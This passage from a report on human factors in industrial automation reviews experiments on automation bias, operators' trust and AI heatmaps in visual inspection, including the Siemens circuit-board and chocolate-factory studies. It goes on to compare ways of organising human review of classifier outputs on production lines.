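- **Incomplete checking.** Six people had not opened all the readings they needed.
- **Looking without taking it in.** Four had opened all of them but could not correctly report what they had seen.
- **Discounting contrary evidence.** One remembered the contradictory readings and followed the aid anyway, without being able to give a clear reason.

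Three of the four people who looked at the readings without taking them in said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, when it had been much too low. They would have seen a normal flow if the aid's diagnosis had been right, so they seem to have remembered what the diagnosis led them to expect. Poor memory is an unlikely explanation, because 73 of the 77 people who rejected the diagnosis could recall all the necessary readings they had checked.

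Eleven errors are too few to show how common each route to error is. Incomplete checking accounted for about 80% of the errors in the study by Bahner and colleagues, but only 7 of the 18 in the first experiment of 2012. Still, the results fit the attentional account well, since only one of these 11 people clearly saw the contrary evidence and rejected it.

The results also suggest that a plant's records of human review can mislead. If the software at an inspection station lets a worker clear a flagged part only after opening its X-ray image, the record will show that the worker opened every image, even if the worker had stopped taking in what the images showed. Requiring workers to open the evidence helps prevent incomplete checking, but it cannot show whether they understood what they saw.

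### Practice with failures

The experiment with 88 students also tested whether experiencing a failure makes people more careful. Half of them received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. All of them then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final, wrong one. The table shows how many people in each group of 22 followed it.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
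|---|---|---|
| No earlier wrong diagnosis | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One wrong diagnosis at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

About 20% of the people who had not experienced a failure before made the error, compared with 4.5% of those who had. The difference is statistically significant, but it is based on only 11 errors, so its true size is uncertain.

Reichenbach and colleagues had expected a long run of correct advice to make people careless. They reasoned that each correct diagnosis raises trust, which reduces checking, and that the habit becomes stronger because skipping a check usually has no bad consequences. Trust did rise during the session, but people were no more likely to follow the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after 5, and they did not open significantly fewer of the necessary readings as the session went on. In the first experiment of 2012, people did gradually open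 fewer readings that were useful but not essential, which saved effort without making their diagnoses worse. The evidence that people gradually become careless is therefore weak, at least over a few hours. Whether someone had ever seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis mattered more than how many correct ones they had seen.

In normal work, an operator may not see a wrong diagnosis for a long time. If an aid is wrong in 1% of cases and an operator deals with five faults a shift, about 37% of new operators (0.99^100) would work 20 shifts, or about a month, without seeing one. Some would fail to recognise the first one they met. This is a strong argument for including wrong diagnoses in training.

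The type of failure matters, though. Bahner and colleagues trained one group with an aid that failed to report two of ten faults, and told them how many they had detected. The other group was told that the aid could fail, but saw no failures in training. Both groups then used the aid for 100 minutes, during which it failed to report the 10th and 13th faults and misdiagnosed the 14th.

People who had experienced missed alarms in training checked the system more often between alarms, opening about 19 readings a minute compared with 14 for people who had not. When the aid first missed a fault, 18% of them failed to notice it in time, compared with 80% of the other group. By the second missed fault, the other group had learned from the first, and the error rates were almost the same (18% and 22%).

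This training had no effect on commission errors. The two groups checked diagnoses equally often, and nearly the same share of each followed the wrong one. By that point, everyone had worked through at least two missed alarms, so they had good reason to doubt the aid. They apparently learned that it could miss a fault but not that it could misdiagnose one. Conversely, in an earlier experiment by the same research group, wrong diagnoses in training made people check diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them watch the system more closely between alarms.

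Training should therefore include an example of each kind of failure that matters. For an inspection model, these are defects it accepts and good parts it flags. For a fault-diagnosis model, they are real faults it misses and confident diagnoses of the wrong component. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. In the Berlin experiment, one early failure did sharply reduce trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. But the participants kept using the aid, and they opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% in the group without the early failure. Occasional failures during training seem worth the temporary loss of trust.

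Parasuraman and Manzey rightly conclude in their review that training does not prevent automation bias, since 2 of the 44 people who had already been given a wrong diagnosis still followed the next one. But reducing that share from 20% to 4.5% would be valuable in most plants if the effect lasted. The experiment followed people for at most two hours after the early failure, so it cannot show whether the effect would last through a year of correct advice.

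### A night without sleep

The Berlin group tested whether tired people check less. In the study, 32 students worked with the aid once during the day and once between 4 and 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. The aid gave its only wrong diagnosis near the end of each student's second session, so half of the students encountered it in the daytime and half at night.

Seven of the 16 people tested in the daytime followed the wrong diagnosis, but only one of the 16 tested at night did. The sleepy participants had also checked the correct diagnoses more carefully. They opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% in the day, and took about three seconds longer over each diagnosis. The researchers suggest that people who knew they were tired made an extra effort to avoid mistakes.

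Because of that effort, participants found the night session more demanding and were slower to click on the icon. Those whose aid had been carrying out the actions also had more difficulty returning to manual control at night.

The students spent only one night in the laboratory, knew the session would end in the morning, and could treat it as a challenge. A crew that has worked for weeks without a day off, like the one at Texas City, may not be able to sustain that effort. The experiment still suggests that a plant should not assume its daytime reviews are safe because everyone is well rested, since an alert person who feels in control may check less than a tired one who is worried about making mistakes.

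### Trust and self-confidence

The AutoCAMS participants could not choose whether to have the aid. In experiments by John Lee and Neville Moray in the early 1990s, people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could control parts of it by hand or leave them to the automation. *Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018), a study of railway signallers, summarises this and related research. People tended to choose manual control when they had more confidence in themselves than in the automation, but they used even unreliable automation when faults made the plant too difficult to run by hand.

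If people compare the automation with themselves in this way, they can come to rely on it more even when it hasn't improved. Bainbridge expected manual skill to fade in automated plants. Operators who notice their skill fading may lose confidence and leave more to the automation, which gives them even less practice. The experiments were too short to test this, but the possibility is another reason to keep operators in practice.

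Trust also responds unevenly to errors. In Lee and Moray's work, a single failure could considerably reduce trust. Balfe and colleagues note that small errors can do so even when they do not affect performance, and that people become less sensitive as errors grow larger. An operator might stop trusting a quality model that works well because of a trivial mistake, such as a wrong unit on the display.

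Researchers disagree about how far distrust spreads. Neville Moray and Bonnie Muir found in a process-control simulation that it could spread from one function of a system to another, whereas Bahner and colleagues found that missed alarms did not make people check diagnoses more. Operators' stated trust in a system is a poor guide to what they do. In the experiment with 88 students, trust recovered after an early failure, but the students continued to check almost everything.

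### Wrong advice and missing advice

An uncertain model can give its best guess or give no advice. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared how these two failures affected people using a decision aid in a process-control simulation. The aid worked correctly several times and then failed without warning, giving one group wrong advice and another group none. Both failures made diagnosis worse, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more.

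This result makes sense if attention is the main problem. When an alarm sounds and no diagnosis appears, the operator knows there is work to do. A wrong diagnosis looks the same as a right one and gives the operator no reason to slow down. The result supports letting a model send uncertain cases to a person without a suggested answer, although this does not help with mistakes the model makes confidently.

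Missing advice is safe only if something else alerts the operator. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, participants got no alarm at all when the aid missed a fault, and 80% of those who had not experienced missed alarms before failed to notice the first such fault in time. A plant should therefore make "no diagnosis available" look different from "no fault found".

### From students to professionals

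Most of this evidence comes from students who used an unfamiliar system for a few hours. Manzey and colleagues argue that engineering students are fairly similar to the people who operate such systems, but acknowledge that in real plants these effects develop over months or years. Balfe and colleagues add that students know little about the work and that their incentives only imitate real ones. Payment for taking part doesn't motivate people as strongly as responsibility for a plant, its workers and its neighbours.

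Professional experience could make the problem better or worse. An experienced operator knows which readings matter and may spot an implausible diagnosis immediately. But an operator who has accepted several thousand correct diagnoses has had far more opportunity to form a habit of accepting them unchecked than a student who has accepted 20.

Studies of pilots suggest that experience does not remove the problem. Manzey and colleagues describe a simulator experiment by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder in which pilots used an aid to deal with ice on the wings or tail. Accurate advice improved their decisions, but with inaccurate advice they did worse than pilots without an aid, often following it even though the aircraft's movement contradicted it. In another simulator study, pilots looked at the autopilot's mode display and still made errors about the mode, much like the students who opened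 a reading without taking it in.

The evidence from nuclear operators is more reassuring. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares automation to a tree, which falls harder the taller it is. By this analogy, more automation should help more when it works and do more harm when it fails. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning tested this idea with licensed nuclear operators in realistic plant simulators and did not find the expected trade-off. Such operators have years of training, follow detailed procedures and work in crews, any of which might protect them.

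These studies give an important reason not to apply laboratory results about the amount of automation directly to control rooms. They are weaker evidence about whether a professional would follow a particular wrong diagnosis. The Berlin experiments also found no clear increase in commission errors with more automation, yet 18 of 42 people made one. A full plant simulator is closer to real work than AutoCAMS, but experimental conditions are harder to control in it and licensed operators are scarce, so these studies could also miss moderate effects.

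Balfe and colleagues observed experienced signallers at work in four British control centres, where they supervised a system that sets routes for trains from the timetable and decides which late trains should go first. The system does not show which route it will set next, so signallers have to predict this from experience. They can turn it off, but they usually block it on one section of track or set a route before it does. Such limited interventions are probably common in factories, where an operator might override one setting and leave the rest to the controller, but few laboratory experiments allow them.

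The researchers observed each signaller for 90 minutes, recorded when they were monitoring, intervening, planning, communicating or doing something unrelated to signalling, and gave them a questionnaire about trust in the automation. Signallers behaved very differently from one another, even under similar workstation conditions. Some aspects of trust differed between those who intervened often and those who intervened rarely. The strongest factor in trust was how well signallers understood the automation, whereas laboratory studies usually find that its reliability and competence matter most.

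One explanation is that the system has run railways for decades and is reliable enough that signallers take its reliability for granted. They need to know when it will make a poor decision so that they can intervene in time. The study did not test whether signallers who understood the system caught more of its mistakes. The signallers may also have been more attentive because an observer was sitting nearby.

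A plant therefore cannot apply an error rate from these experiments to its own operators. Even among students who had never seen the aid make a mistake, the share who followed its first wrong diagnosis ranged from 20% to 74% across experiments. The evidence is much stronger that trained people can follow wrong advice while the correct information is on their screen, and that warning them to check the aid is not enough to prevent this.

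## Inspectors working with image classifiers

In visual inspection, the evidence for and against a classifier's verdict is usually in a single image, so the inspector does not have to open hidden readings as the AutoCAMS students did. However, the inspector may have only a few seconds to find a defect that covers a tiny part of the image. A classifier can help by giving a verdict or score for the whole image and by marking where the defect seems to be.

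### Scores and heatmaps

A score indicates how suspicious the image is but not where to look. A heatmap is a coloured layer over the image that marks the areas that most affected the score. One simple way to make a heatmap is occlusion, in which software covers a small patch of the image with a grey square, runs the model again and records how much the score changes. It repeats this across the whole image and colours each patch by the size of the change. If covering one solder joint brings a suspicious score back to normal, that joint gets the brightest colour. Other methods calculate a similar map from the activity inside the network.

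A system trained only on good parts can produce an anomaly heatmap, which colours each area by how much it differs from a good part. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) includes a heatmap of a circuit board and explains that it shows where the anomaly is, but not its cause or the type of defect. The study examines whether explanations written by a language model help people read such maps. It measures how well people feel they understand the maps and how much they trust them, which is different from how many defects they find.

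A heatmap can look convincing and still mark the wrong part of an image. Engineers can test this by blanking out pixels, starting with those the heatmap ranks highest, and plotting how the model's score changes. If the heatmap has found the pixels that matter, the score falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) reports this test on four networks that classify wafer maps, which are diagrams of the failed chips on a silicon wafer. With the heatmap method that best suited each network, the area under the curve ranged from 0.211 to 0.525. A method that runs the model on many randomly masked copies of the image gave an area of about 0.1 for all four networks.

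When Jia and colleagues blurred the pixels instead of blanking them, the ranking of the networks reversed. A plant therefore has to test a heatmap method with its own model and images rather than rely on the method's reputation. Even a good result shows only that the heatmap matches the model. If the model rejected a board because of a shadow, an accurate heatmap will mark the shadow.

### The Siemens experiment

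The most direct factory evidence on heatmaps comes from a Siemens electronics plant in Zug, Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked workers there to approve or reject 200 photographs of printed circuit boards. Of these boards, 28 had a fault such as a missing or wrong component. The workers had 35 minutes, or about 10 seconds per image, and could always see a reference picture of a faultless board.

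The model had learned from 200 other photographs, all of good boards. It scored each new board from 0 to 100 for similarity to those boards, and a score below 90 indicated a probable defect. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to see either the score alone or the score with an anomaly heatmap. They told the workers that the model could make mistakes, but not how often.

The final sample was 48 workers with an average of 13.8 years' experience, 22 with the score alone and 26 with the heatmap. Together they made 9,600 assessments. The main measure was balanced accuracy, which gives good and defective boards equal weight:

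balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of good boards approved + share of defective boards rejected)

A worker who approved everything would be right on 86% of the images but have a balanced accuracy of 50%. The model alone approved 169 of the 172 good boards and rejected 26 of the 28 defective ones, for a balanced accuracy of 95.6%.

| | Worker with score | Worker with score and heatmap | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
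| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards rejected | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Right outputs overruled | 6.5% | 1.4% | – |
| Wrong outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |
| Approximate errors in 200 images | 13 | 3 | 5 |

The heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 12.0. Both groups of workers took about five seconds per image, so the heatmap did not slow them down.

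Workers who saw only the score made more errors than the model alone. On average they corrected about four of its five mistakes but overruled about 13 of its 195 correct outputs. A worker who notices an odd-looking component cannot tell from a score of 94 whether the model has taken that component into account. A heatmap that leaves the component blue at least shows that the component closely matches the good boards.

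Nineteen of the 26 workers with heatmaps had higher balanced accuracy than the model. But as a group they rejected almost exactly the same share of defective boards as the model, so their average advantage came from approving more of the good ones. The overruling figures suggest they usually caught the two defective boards the model had missed, but also approved about two it had correctly flagged. On these images, adding a worker with a heatmap to the model would have reduced false rejects without reducing escapes.

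The result for wrong outputs depends on only five images, the same for everyone, and a model with different mistakes might be harder to correct. The groups also lost different numbers of workers, and five of the six who ran out of time had seen only the score. This probably does not explain the result, because Senoner and colleagues still found a difference of about eight points when they included all the excluded workers. The World Economic Forum's figure on inspectors who wrongly overruled advice probably comes from this study, so the two should not count as separate evidence.

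The factory experiment had no group working without AI, because only 56 workers were available and the researchers wanted the two groups with AI to be as large as possible. It therefore shows that a heatmap is better than a score alone, but not whether either is better than having experienced workers inspect the boards by themselves.

An online repeat of the task with 430 people who were not inspectors did include an unaided group. Balanced accuracy was 72.4% without help, 81.4% with the score and 87.6% with the heatmap. The score helped these beginners, but all three groups did much worse than the model alone. Experienced workers are probably more accurate without help and may gain less from a score.

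### The chocolate-factory experiments

Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) deliberately tested heatmaps that marked the wrong place, which the Siemens study did not do. Their paper, *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, reports two laboratory experiments that simulated inspection in a chocolate factory.

Thirty people from a university participant pool in Dresden looked at photographs of a mould containing 81 chocolate bars. Each mould had either no fault or one small fault, such as an air bubble, a hair or a fracture. Before each photograph, a message showed whether the AI had classified the chocolate as faulty. In half of the AI-supported trials, a red box also marked the supposed fault when the verdict was "faulty". Participants had five seconds to decide.

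The AI was simulated, so the researchers could choose its mistakes. Each set of 90 moulds contained:

- 42 faulty moulds with a right verdict and the box on the fault
- 21 good moulds with a right verdict and no box
- 9 faulty moulds that the AI called good, with no box
- 9 good moulds that the AI called faulty, with the box on a good bar
- 9 faulty moulds with a right verdict but the box on the wrong bar

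Müller and colleagues describe this system as 70% reliable because they count a misplaced box as an error, although its verdict was right for 80% of the moulds.

Participants made errors on 8.7% of moulds with the boxes and 14.3% without them. They were also faster with the boxes, taking 1.6 seconds instead of 1.9. The second experiment used 30 new participants, an evenly lit mould and only fractures, the hardest fault to see. The error rate was 12.5% with the boxes and 24.3% without them.

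Participants in the second experiment who saw only a verdict did worse than the system alone, as did the Siemens workers who saw only a score. If they had accepted every verdict, they would have made errors on 20% of moulds. In the first experiment, error rates with a verdict alone did not differ from those in unaided trials. Participants apparently gained little from knowing that a mould was probably faulty if they did not know where to look.

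The average benefit of the boxes conceals a large difference between the kinds of AI output:

| Error rate | First experiment, no box | First experiment, box | Second experiment, no box | Second experiment, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, box on the fault | 19.3% | 5.0% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Faulty, box on the wrong bar | 17.2% | 27.4% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Faulty, AI called it good | 23.3% | 25.9% | 43.1% | 50.9% |
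| Good, AI called it good | 1.9% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Good, AI called it faulty | 7.9% | 8.1% | 9.5% | 6.7% |

Only the differences in the top two rows are statistically significant. The "no box" figures for wrongly placed boxes come from matching moulds for which participants saw only the correct verdict.

Judging from eye-tracking data, most of the additional errors with misplaced boxes probably occurred because participants never looked at the fault. In the second experiment, participants spent 1.6 seconds looking at the rest of the mould when a box marked the wrong bar, compared with 2.6 seconds when there was no box, and they looked at the fault in 53.6% of trials instead of 74.9%. In the first experiment, search time fell from 1.2 to 0.7 seconds, and the share of trials in which participants looked at the fault fell from 85.8% to 75.5%. In some trials, though, participants looked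 straight at the fault and still passed the mould.

Participants seem to have made these errors because they checked the marked bar, found nothing wrong with it and concluded that the AI had raised a false alarm. Automation bias in its usual form does not explain the errors, because the AI's verdict was right and anyone who accepted it blindly would have answered correctly. The shortcut of checking the marked bar worked well on real false alarms, where it cut the average time in the second experiment from 4.1 to 3.1 seconds without increasing errors.

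How often would boxes have to be misplaced before they did more harm than good? In the second experiment, a correct box reduced errors by 30.8 percentage points and a misplaced one increased them by 24.8. If a share *m* of the boxes on correctly flagged faulty moulds are misplaced, the boxes reduce errors on those moulds as long as

30.8 × (1 − *m*) > 24.8 × *m*

which means *m* can be as high as about 55%. This assumes that people would react to a misplaced box in the same way however rare it was. Earlier research that Müller and colleagues review suggests otherwise. People rely more on a visual marker that is usually right, so they make more errors when it is occasionally wrong.

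The design of the marker also affects what people find. In one study of medical images, compared with dashed circles, complete circles around suspected tumours made people better at finding tumours inside the circle but worse at finding those outside it. A correct marker can also cause problems. In another chocolate study by Müller's group, some moulds had several faults, and a few participants stopped looking for others once a box had marked one.

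### Why the two studies lead to different advice

The Siemens result suggests that plants should add heatmaps to their inspection screens. The chocolate result suggests doing so only after checking that the highlights are usually in the right place. The experiments differed in several ways that could explain this:

| | Siemens | Chocolate factory |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 48 experienced workers | 30 people from a university pool in each experiment |
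| Model | Real; right on 97.5% of images | Simulated; verdict right on 80% |
| Flawed outputs | 3 false rejects and 2 escapes in 200 images | 9 false alarms, 9 misses and 9 misplaced boxes in 90 images |
| Share of items with defects | 14% | 67% |

The most important difference between the two studies is probably the kinds of error involved. Both found that people benefit from correct highlights, but only Müller and colleagues tested what happens when the verdict is right and the highlight is wrong. At Siemens, this combination may have been rare or absent, because the score and the heatmap both came from comparing the board with good ones. It is more likely when a separate method calculates the heatmap after a neural network has made its decision, as with the wafer maps.

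Experience probably explains less, because heatmaps improved the online beginners' balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, almost as much as the Siemens workers'. The workers know what normal variation looks like and might keep searching when a highlighted area is intact, but people do not need years of practice to benefit from accurate heatmaps.

A more reliable model could make this mistake more or less common. Participants in the chocolate study saw a flawed output on about one mould in three, so they had good reason to be suspicious. Inspectors whose highlights had been right for months might search even less after finding an empty one. But a better model with a well-tested heatmap would also give them fewer chances to make the mistake.

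Before a plant shows heatmaps to its inspectors, engineers should run the system on parts with known defects and count how often the brightest area covers the defect. Inspectors also need to know that the system can classify a part correctly but highlight the wrong area. If the highlighted area looks fine, they should search the rest of the part before passing it.

### X-ray images and non-destructive testing

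Circuit boards and chocolate moulds are easy to judge in one respect, because almost any visible difference from the standard is a fault. Non-destructive testing, which uses methods such as X-rays and ultrasound to find hidden flaws, often produces more ambiguous images. A dark patch in an X-ray of a casting may be a pore or just a change in thickness. Marija Bertovic, who researches human factors in this field, has warned that inspectors can rely too much on automated aids when they evaluate such data.

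Senoner and colleagues also ran a version of their experiment with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. The model was weaker than the one at Siemens. It found five of the seven images with lesions and wrongly flagged three of the other 43. Heatmaps raised the radiologists' balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, while the model alone scored 82.2%.

The heatmaps made the radiologists more willing to accept correct outputs but apparently no better at finding wrong ones. Radiologists with heatmaps overruled 50.8% of the model's mistakes, compared with 57.7% for those with only a score. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, compared with the model's 71.4%, and the heatmaps helped by reducing false alarms. When an image is hard to interpret, a bright spot may show the inspector where to look but not whether the spot is a flaw.

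Müller and colleagues also describe studies of mammograms in which software marked suspicious areas. When it marked healthy tissue in an image that had cancer elsewhere, readers tended to conclude that the patient was healthy, much like the participants who passed a faulty mould after finding an intact bar in the box. The markers helped less skilled readers but made highly skilled ones perform worse. Inspectors of welds or castings might well react the same way, though industrial work differs from medicine in the images, the training and the consequences of a mistake. A plant should therefore test an aid on both its newest and its most experienced inspectors, using images of its own parts.

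### Why inspectors miss rare defects

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when at most one image in ten contains one. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport security staff. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note that targets appear in well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and baggage checks.

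*Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* gives two possible reasons why people miss rare targets. People who rarely see a target may demand stronger evidence before reporting one, and they may stop searching too soon. Lapses of attention could be a third reason. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses of rare targets to such lapses in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, a study of 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials.

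Demanding stronger evidence can be a sensible response to rare defects. Suppose an inspector's impression of each part amounts to a number that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for good parts and on 3 for defective ones. The inspector rejects every part above a threshold *t*. If a share *π* of parts are defective, an escape costs *C*_E and a false reject costs *C*_F, the cheapest threshold is

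*t* = 1.5 + ⅓ ln[(1 − *π*) *C*_F / (*π* *C*_E)]

An inspector who treats both errors as equally serious, and so tries to be right as often as possible, sets *t* at 1.5 when half the parts are defective and misses about 7% of defects. When only 1% are defective, the inspector raises *t* to 3.03 and misses 51%.

If an escape costs 100 times as much as a false reject, as in the earlier cost example, the threshold *t* returns to 1.5 and the miss rate returns to 7%. The inspector would also reject about 7% of the good parts. A plant that judges inspectors by their total number of errors, or complains about every false reject, gives them a reason to set the threshold too high. Adjusting the threshold does not help if the inspector has stopped searching or is thinking about something else.

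*Pairing human and machine-vision in industrial inspection tasks* describes a related problem in repeated inspection, which it calls the fault rate effect. Each round removes some defects, so the next inspector encounters fewer and finds a smaller share of those that remain. Adding a second and third inspection therefore helps less than it would if every inspector found the same share.

A classifier makes defects common among the parts it flags and extremely rare among those it accepts. On the example line, about a third of flagged parts are defective, compared with roughly one in 2,000 accepted parts. Auditing the accepted parts is harder. If the auditor misses 30% of defects, a week of audits has only about a 63% chance of revealing a fall in the classifier's detection rate to 70%, compared with the 84% calculated earlier for an auditor who misses none.

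### Experiments with too many defects

The Siemens and chocolate experiments had to use many defective items, because otherwise participants would have seen too few to measure. At Siemens, 26 of the 29 boards that the model scored below 90 were defective. If the model had the same error rates on a set of boards of which 1% were defective, only about 35% of the boards it scored below 90 would be defective. Workers would see mostly false alarms and might start to dismiss low scores too readily.

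Senoner and colleagues acknowledge that defects were more common in the experiment than in normal work, but argue that this hardly affected the comparison because both groups saw the same images. This makes it reasonable to credit the heatmap with the improvement. The experiment does not show that the improvement would be as large in a plant with few defects, or that workers there would still catch 93% of them.

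The frequency of faults also affects how likely a mould is to be faulty when the AI puts a box on an intact bar. In the chocolate experiments, half of these moulds had a fault elsewhere, so passing them was right only half the time. If only 1% of moulds were faulty and the AI's error rates stayed the same, about one in 200 of these moulds would have a fault. Passing them without searching further would nearly always be right, and inspectors would rarely learn from experience that it can be wrong.

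Müller and colleagues point out that high defect rates are realistic for some jobs, such as reviewing only images that a model has flagged as doubtful. Results from an experiment with a high defect rate apply better to reviewing flagged parts than to inspecting everything the line makes.

Reducing the effect of rarity is difficult. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven changes, including having people search in pairs and making participants respond more slowly. The only change that increased detection of rare targets was adding short periods in which targets were common and participants received feedback on their answers, but it also increased false alarms. This might still be worthwhile in a factory, since a false reject usually costs much less than an escape.

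### Learning to inspect with an AI

Inspectors can search beyond a highlight only if they know what a defect looks like, and training with a classifier may prevent them from learning this. *Practice With Less AI Makes Perfect* (2024) tested this with 102 students in a training factory in Aix-en-Provence, France. For training, the students checked 30 partly assembled snowshoes, six of which had an assembly error, and finished assembling the good ones. Each student worked with no AI, with an AI that made the decision, or with an AI that suggested a decision the student could reject. All of them then checked another 30 without AI.

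Students whose AI made the decisions gained less skill and were less engaged during training than students whose AI gave suggestions. The students who received suggestions also coped better when the researchers took the AI away. The simplest explanation is that people learn to inspect by making decisions.

But the AIs also differed in accuracy. The one that made the decisions was always right, while the one that gave suggestions missed one of the six errors, and the researchers had told students how reliable it was. Students could therefore have benefited partly from knowing that the AI might miss something, which gave them a reason to look for themselves. A plant should show new inspectors examples of wrong outputs and also have them decide on each part themselves.

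## How human review is organised on a production line

Even a skilled inspector can correct only the outputs that reach the inspection station. Managers can send inspectors every part, only the parts the model flags, or a random sample of the parts it accepts. They can also have someone supervise the line, with the power to stop it. The table compares these arrangements on the example line, where a model judges 10,000 parts a day, flags 95 defective parts and 198 good ones, and accepts 5 defective ones. The comparison assumes an inspector spends five seconds on each part, about as long as workers in the Siemens heatmap experiment spent on each photograph.

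| Arrangement | Parts reviewed a day | Time needed | Escapes the reviewer could catch | False rejects the reviewer could rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every output | 10,000 | 13.9 hours | 5 | 198 |
| Flags only | 293 | 24 minutes | 0 | 198 |
| Audit of 300 accepted parts | 300 | 25 minutes | 0.15 on average | 0 |
| Supervision | None individually | The whole shift | Only long runs of errors | Only long runs of errors |

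These times leave out handling. An inspector who has to fetch a board and put it under a microscope needs much longer than five seconds.

### Reviewing every output

The reviewer receives each part, or its image, with the model's verdict and decides whether the part moves on. Only this arrangement lets a person correct both missed defects and false rejects across all parts.

Checking the day's parts would take nearly two eight-hour shifts without a break. *DualFusionNet*, a paper on automatic fabric inspection, cites textile research that found inspectors can stay visually focused for only 10 to 30 minutes. Even if each stint lasted the full 30 minutes, the work would take 28 stints.

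The plant also needs a rule for disagreements between the reviewer and the model. *DVQI* (2023), which presents a commercial inspection system, cites a study by Sandia National Laboratories in which inspectors missed 20% to 30% of defects across several kinds of task. Suppose the reviewer misses 25%. If the reviewer's verdict is final, 25 defective parts escape each day, five times as many as with the model alone. If either can reject a part, one or two defective parts escape, but the reviewer cannot clear the 198 good parts that the model flagged.

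A third rule is to send every disagreement to a slower, more reliable examination. If the reviewer also rejects 2% of good parts, this rule would send about 415 parts a day to that examination. All these figures assume that the reviewer catches the model's misses as easily as other defects, which is optimistic because the misses are rarer and may be harder to see.

Grouping outputs reduces the number of decisions workers have to make. GM's *How smarter AI tools help build better vehicles* describes a system that checks every weld on every car body. Workers confirm the welds for a whole vehicle on a dashboard, then use the same dashboard to inspect the vehicle in person. Because one confirmation covers many results, a worker is less likely to question any single one.

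Full review is easier to justify when outputs are few and mistakes are costly, as with drafting a work instruction or releasing a batch. In *AI Systems May Be Creating Hidden Risk on the Factory Floor* (Moore, 2026), Chris Draper, who runs an AI company, calls full review very safe but inefficient, because a plant gains little from automation if a person has to approve every output.

### Reviewing only the flags

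When the line sends only flagged parts to the reviewer, the reviewer either confirms the defect, so that the part goes to repair or scrap, or releases the part as good. Even a perfect reviewer would leave the example line's 5 escapes, because those parts never reach the station. If the reviewer wrongly releases a share *r* of the 95 defective parts,

daily escapes = 5 + 95*r*

At *r* = 5%, escapes rise from 5 to 9.75, so a reviewer who is right about 95% of the defective parts they review still nearly doubles the number that escape. At the 25% used above, about 29 would escape. Flag review can therefore reduce false rejects but cannot reduce escapes.

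A second person could check every release, about 200 parts, in another 17 minutes. If the second reviewer also missed 5% of defects, and the two made their mistakes independently, the extra escapes would fall from 4.75 to about 0.24 a day. In practice, the two reviewers would probably miss some of the same defects, especially if both judged from the same image.

Flag review also becomes rushed when the model gets worse. If a new surface finish tripled the false rejects, the reviewer would receive 689 parts a day, which is 57 minutes of work. With only 24 minutes available, the reviewer would have about two seconds per part. Letting flagged parts wait in a holding area would protect the time for each decision, as long as the area is large enough and nobody releases parts just to empty it.

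### Verification stations for circuit boards

Electronics plants have long experience with this arrangement. A machine prints solder paste on a bare circuit board, another places the components, and an oven melts the solder. An automated optical inspection machine then photographs the board, measures features such as a component's offset or rotation, and compares them with limits that engineers have set. Boards with every measurement within its limits move on, and the rest go to a manual station, where an operator decides whether each flagged point is a real defect or a "false call". Many of these machines use fixed limits instead of a trained model, but the operator's task is the same.

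Most flags are false. *Data of automated optical inspection of surface-mounted technology electronic production* (Pfab, Eichler and colleagues, 2024) contains 132 days of records from one Siemens line in Bavaria. The machine sent 440,274 soldering points to the manual station, and operators judged 4,622 of them defective, or about 1%. On an average day, an operator had to find 35 real defects among roughly 3,300 flags. At five seconds per flag, this would take 4.6 hours.

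A plant in Northern Ireland had almost the same ratio. Kogileru, McBride and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Development of a Robust Tolerance Optimisation Framework*, counted 54,019 false flags and 544 real defects in solder inspections of 917 kinds of part. They recalculated the tolerance limits from past measurements, which would have cut the false flags by 18% but still left 81 for every real defect.

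All 544 defects stayed above the new limits, but this was largely guaranteed because the method adjusts the limits to keep known defects flagged. A separate test on 78 defects held back from the calculation is better evidence. It found no misses, which by the clean-test formula supports a miss rate below about 4%. The test could not include defects that the original limits had already let through.

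Much less is known about how well the operators perform. Pfab and colleagues warn that one person made each judgement and that the error rate is unknown. On another line, a second operator used a microscope to re-examine every point that the first had called bad. *Detecting Manufacturing Defects in PCBs via Data-Centric Machine Learning* (Rao, Heidary and Williams, 2023) reports that nearly 20% of these points had no defect. Nobody re-examined the points that the first operator had called good, so the data do not show how many defects that operator let through.

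This line double-checks rejections but not releases. The second check keeps good boards from being scrapped, but if an escaped defect costs much more than a scrapped board, double-checking releases could save more money. It would also take much longer on a line where nearly all flags are false, because most flagged boards are released, so a plant might limit it to the components whose failure does the most harm.

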